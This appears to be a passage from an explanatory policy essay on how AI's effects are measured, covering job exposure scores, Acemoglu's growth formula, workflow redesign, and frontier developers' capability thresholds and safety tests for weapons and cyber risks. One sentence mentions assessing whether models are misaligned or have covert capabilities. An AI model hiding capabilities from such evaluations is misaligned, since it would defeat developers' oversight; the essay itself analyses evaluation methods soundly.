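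Truck driving worries aleximas more than management consulting does, although consultants have higher exposure scores. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and most of a long-haul driver's job is a single task. A consultant has seven or eight, and can spend the time AI saves on tasks it can't do. The argument is sound, but counting tasks is a weak way to apply it, because the count depends on how finely someone has divided the job. A better measure would be how much of the wage bill a firm could stop paying if it automated a given group of tasks.

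The number of jobs also depends on demand. If ten workers who each make one calculator a day become ten times as productive, a firm that still sells ten calculators a day needs only one of them. If lower prices raise sales to 200 a day, it needs 20 workers.

Layoffs may come with little warning. One reader of the essay commented that firms might wait until a single task remained and then replace the whole job at once. Average exposure could then rise for years without any layoffs. A ministry would do better to track outcomes, such as job advertisements and benefit claims, and use exposure to decide where to look. Equitable Growth cites a California tracker that found rising unemployment claims among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in technology or lived in San Francisco. Its creators caution that other economic changes could explain the pattern.

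The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Lund and colleagues describe a study of job advertisements in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who separated automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it. Only the second kind predicted stagnant wages and job losses. An average exposure score weights both kinds equally.

### Forecasting growth

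Growth forecasts need the share of the economy's costs that AI affects and the size of the savings. The best-known calculation is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated it in 2024. The published version, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses the work task as its unit and weights tasks by cost:

productivity gain = share of costs in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

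Acemoglu took 19.9% as the share of work exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, which makes 4.6%. Experiments suggested savings of about 27% in labor costs. Because labor is only part of the cost of production, this becomes 14.4% of total costs. The result is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a 0.66% rise over ten years in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn.

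Counting workers or unweighted tasks would give the wrong answer here because speeding up expensive work saves more money. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds when the changes are small and prices reflect costs. With larger changes, the result also depends on how easily firms can switch to the work that has become cheaper. Kwa's σ measured this ease of switching for research. In the table, one task accounts for 20% of total costs.

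| Ease of switching to the cheaper work | Fall in total costs if the task becomes 10% cheaper | Fall in total costs if it becomes 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 0) | 2.0% | 18% |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | 2.1% | 37% |
| High (σ = 2) | 2.2% | 64% |

Acemoglu's formula gives 2% and 18%. It works well for small cost savings, but it could greatly underestimate the effect of AI that makes work ten times cheaper.

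At the savings Acemoglu assumed, errors in the inputs matter more than errors in the formula. The 23% of exposed work that he assumed firms would automate comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. If firms automated all of the exposed work, the same formula would give 2.9% instead of 0.66%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied by putting other published estimates into the same framework, and obtained between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth per year. Their median of 0.68 per year is about as large as Acemoglu's total for ten years.

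In November 2025, Anthropic made a similar calculation from Claude conversations and estimated an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth per year. In January 2026, it cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after accounting for tasks Claude failed. Labor productivity also rises when firms invest in more equipment, so these figures are not directly comparable with Acemoglu's.

Other critics object that the formula counts cheaper production but not faster research. A cost saving raises output once, while faster research can raise the growth rate. If AI doubled productivity growth from 1% to 2% a year, productivity after ten years would be about 10% higher than it would have been without AI. We can't tell from task-level cost savings whether AI will raise growth this way. A whole laboratory or research field is a better unit for that question, though its pace is much harder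 to measure.

### Redesigning work in a firm

A manager needs to know whether the whole workflow will deliver acceptable results sooner or more cheaply, so the right unit is the workflow as that firm runs it, including checks and corrections. Task scores leave out the handovers between people and AI, so a manager who relies on them may keep a person on a step that would be cheaper to include in a sequence of steps done by AI.

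Suppose drafting a report takes five hours and reviewing it takes one. With AI, drafting takes one hour, reviewing takes three, and corrections take another. Drafting time falls by 80%, but total time falls by only 17%, from six hours to five. A firm could measure the overall effect by randomly assigning incoming requests to the old and new processes, timing each one until someone accepts the result, and counting the errors that turn up later.

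Records of who passes work to whom would help a firm choose which processes to test. For researchers without such records, Lund and colleagues suggest using job advertisements and workflow studies to learn how tasks depend on each other. They also describe a survey in which Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks. Workers did not want to hand over some tasks even where AI could do them. These tasks would still count as candidates for automation under an exposure score.

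### What capability thresholds describe

Most capability thresholds describe what a certain type of actor could achieve with a model. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. A model reaches another threshold, for new weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model to go from design to dissemination without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

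OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical capability as one that could create unprecedented new pathways. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses whether a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes lower barriers to chemical, biological and cyber attacks among the risks that developers must assess. It leaves developers to define their own measurable risk levels, based on what their models can do.

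The evidence usually covers a smaller unit than the threshold does.

| Threshold | Actor | Outcome | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (Anthropic) | People with basic technical training | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Exams, written plans, novices' laboratory tasks |
| New weapons (Anthropic) | A well-funded team without a leading specialist | Everything from design to dissemination | Experts' written plans, design problems |
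| Critical cyber capability (OpenAI) | The model, given a high-level goal | A novel attack on a hardened target | Puzzles, simulated networks |
| AI research (Anthropic) | The whole company | Twice the usual rate of AI progress | Benchmark trends, staff surveys, output of code |

The cyber evidence matches its threshold most closely, because a test on a simulated network covers most of an attack. In biology, even the Active Site trial covered only part of production and none of deployment. Google DeepMind's wording is the hardest to match with evidence, since no capability test measures the number of attempts or their severity.

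The baseline also matters. Anthropic measures how much help a team gets toward new weapons relative to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If evaluators instead compared each model only with the one before it, ten releases in a row could each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10%. Together they would raise it 2.6-fold, but no single comparison would show an increase of more than 10%.

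The unit in Anthropic's threshold for AI research has grown over time. The version history in Anthropic (2026) mentions a 2024 test built on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By March 2025, one threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The threshold is now a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, or models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that "double" refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. By Kwa's formula, doubling researchers' output would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, so the productivity reading would set a much lower threshold.

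On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that the model had not met it. The statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the prospectus statement is based on the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. More thorough testing of Mythos 5.2 would not have settled whether the company had met the threshold.

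Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead of passing a fixed set of tests, because it cannot yet specify which evaluations will settle such questions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such an argument can combine evidence about steps, workflows and safeguards, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a test score, especially when the developer redacts the evidence.

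### What separate step tests can rule out

Step tests are better at ruling out success than at demonstrating it. A workflow can't succeed more often than its weakest step, and it can't fail more often than the failure rates of all its steps added together. If pᵢ is the chance of success at step i within the workflow, the completion rate P lies in the range

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P ≤ smallest pᵢ

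If five steps each have a 90% success rate, the probability P of completing the whole workflow could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 90%, if they always fail together. The product rule gives 59%, one point in this range. With ten such steps, the range is 0% to 90%. High scores on every step are therefore weak evidence that anyone can complete the workflow, even before allowing for steps that are harder in sequence than alone. A low score is more informative, because a single step at 1% limits P to at most 1%, regardless of the others.

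That limit applies only if nobody else can supply the step, such as a hired specialist or a paid service. Criminals sell login details for company networks, so a model that can't break in from outside may still be useful to someone who has bought a password. The relevant pᵢ is the success rate of an actor with all the help they can get, which may be far higher than the rate measured by testing the model alone.

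Completing the whole workflow is strong evidence that a model can do it under the test's conditions, which on Zero Energy did not include active defenders. Failure is harder to interpret, partly because evaluators can run only a few attempts. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. The difference matters when someone can make many attempts, because 1,000 attempts at a 1% success rate would produce ten successes on average.

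A model that can't complete a workflow may still help people who can do the steps it fails at. The Active Site trial, for instance, tested only novices, so it could not rule out a larger benefit for a team with one skilled member.

Test results are often ambiguous, so the burden of proof can matter as much as the unit of analysis. In 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out a danger has to adopt stricter safeguards unless it has convincing evidence that the model lacks the capability. If it acted only on proof of danger, it could carry on as before with the same ambiguous result.

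### Quick tests and slow trials

The main argument for small units is that developers can test them in time to act. According to METR's article on the Active Site trial, companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, but the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Developers can rerun exam questions on every new model and compare the scores, which can reveal progress before anyone completes a workflow.

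Question-based tests are cheaper to start with than trials with human participants, though not always by much. The virology test cost an estimated $0.4 million, about a fifth as much as the trial. But models overtake experts on many such tests within months. After that, a high score no longer separates a harmless model from a dangerous one, and developers need new questions. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use costs relatively little.

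Supporters of larger units reply that an early warning is of little use if it is often false. Exam scores had led experts to expect much larger effects than the Active Site trial found. But trials can understate what people could eventually do with the models, and each trial covers only one route to harm. Neither kind of test can replace the other, which leaves the practical question of which decisions should wait for which results.

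METR's article separates the decision of when to start developing safeguards from the decision of when they must work reliably. Filters for dangerous requests can take months to develop, so rising scores on exams or single steps are a good reason to begin. If the alarm turns out to be false, the company has done some engineering work that it may need later anyway. Evidence from whole workflows is more useful for deciding how strict the filters should be, because strict filters also block legitimate researchers.

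The article's proposal to check quick tests against a trial about twice a year works only if the developer can reverse a release. A company that hosts its own model can tighten safeguards after a worrying trial, but once it publishes the model's weights, other people can keep using them whatever the trial finds. A developer planning to publish weights should therefore wait for stronger evidence or act on the most worrying of the quick results.

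### Reporting more than one number

Mouchel and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an exposure index for policy should state the choices behind it, show how the results change under other choices, and re-estimate it as AI changes. They stored every model's rating, so they can recalculate each headline number without running the models again. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* recommends basing ratings on outside evidence and giving reasons that readers can inspect.

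Combining several exposure scores can also improve predictions. Frank and colleagues, cited by Lund and colleagues, found that individual scores were weakly correlated with each other and sometimes ranked occupations in opposite ways. No single score predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations, and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region explained. However, a combination that predicts past unemployment well may not predict the effects of newer AI, and the combined number makes the choices behind each score harder to see.

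Publishing the alternatives is clearly better than hiding them, and with stored ratings it takes almost no extra work. But a long table of results lets people pick the one they like. The MIT index fitted to Claude usage gives between 8.6 million and 45 million exposed workers, depending on how much credit it gives for software that hasn't been built yet. The low end suits a reader who wants to know what today's chatbots can do, and a figure nearer the high end suits one planning for a decade of new software. Researchers could reduce cherry-picking by naming the decision each version suits before they calculate the results, much as the Active Site team registered its primary outcome.

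Safety evaluators could report both step scores and completion rates from the same runs. They would also need to report the number of attempts, the budget, the help participants received and the parts of the workflow the test left out. Publishing all of this for biological tests could help attackers, so some of it may have to go only to regulators or outside reviewers.

Even so, better measures may not change how people use them. The 2023 ratings remain popular in policy work although several groups have published alternatives. Cohere (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund and the OECD have cited their headline figures, and that US Senate proposals refer to them. Caveats don't always help either. aleximas describes how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a weekend project that used a language model to rank occupations by how digital they are. Karpathy warned on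 his website that the ranking was not a forecast of job losses, but people shared it on social media as one.

Lund and colleagues conclude that governments should rely less on predictions and prepare for several scenarios, with triggers agreed in advance for each response. They also favor measures that would help whichever forecast turned out to be right, such as stronger worker protections and early-warning systems. Policy would then depend less on any one index, but each trigger would still need a unit and a cut-off. A trigger based on benefit claims responds to real job losses, but only after they happen. One based on exposure would come earlier but raise more false alarms. Choosing between them means deciding how much unnecessary spending is acceptable to help people sooner.
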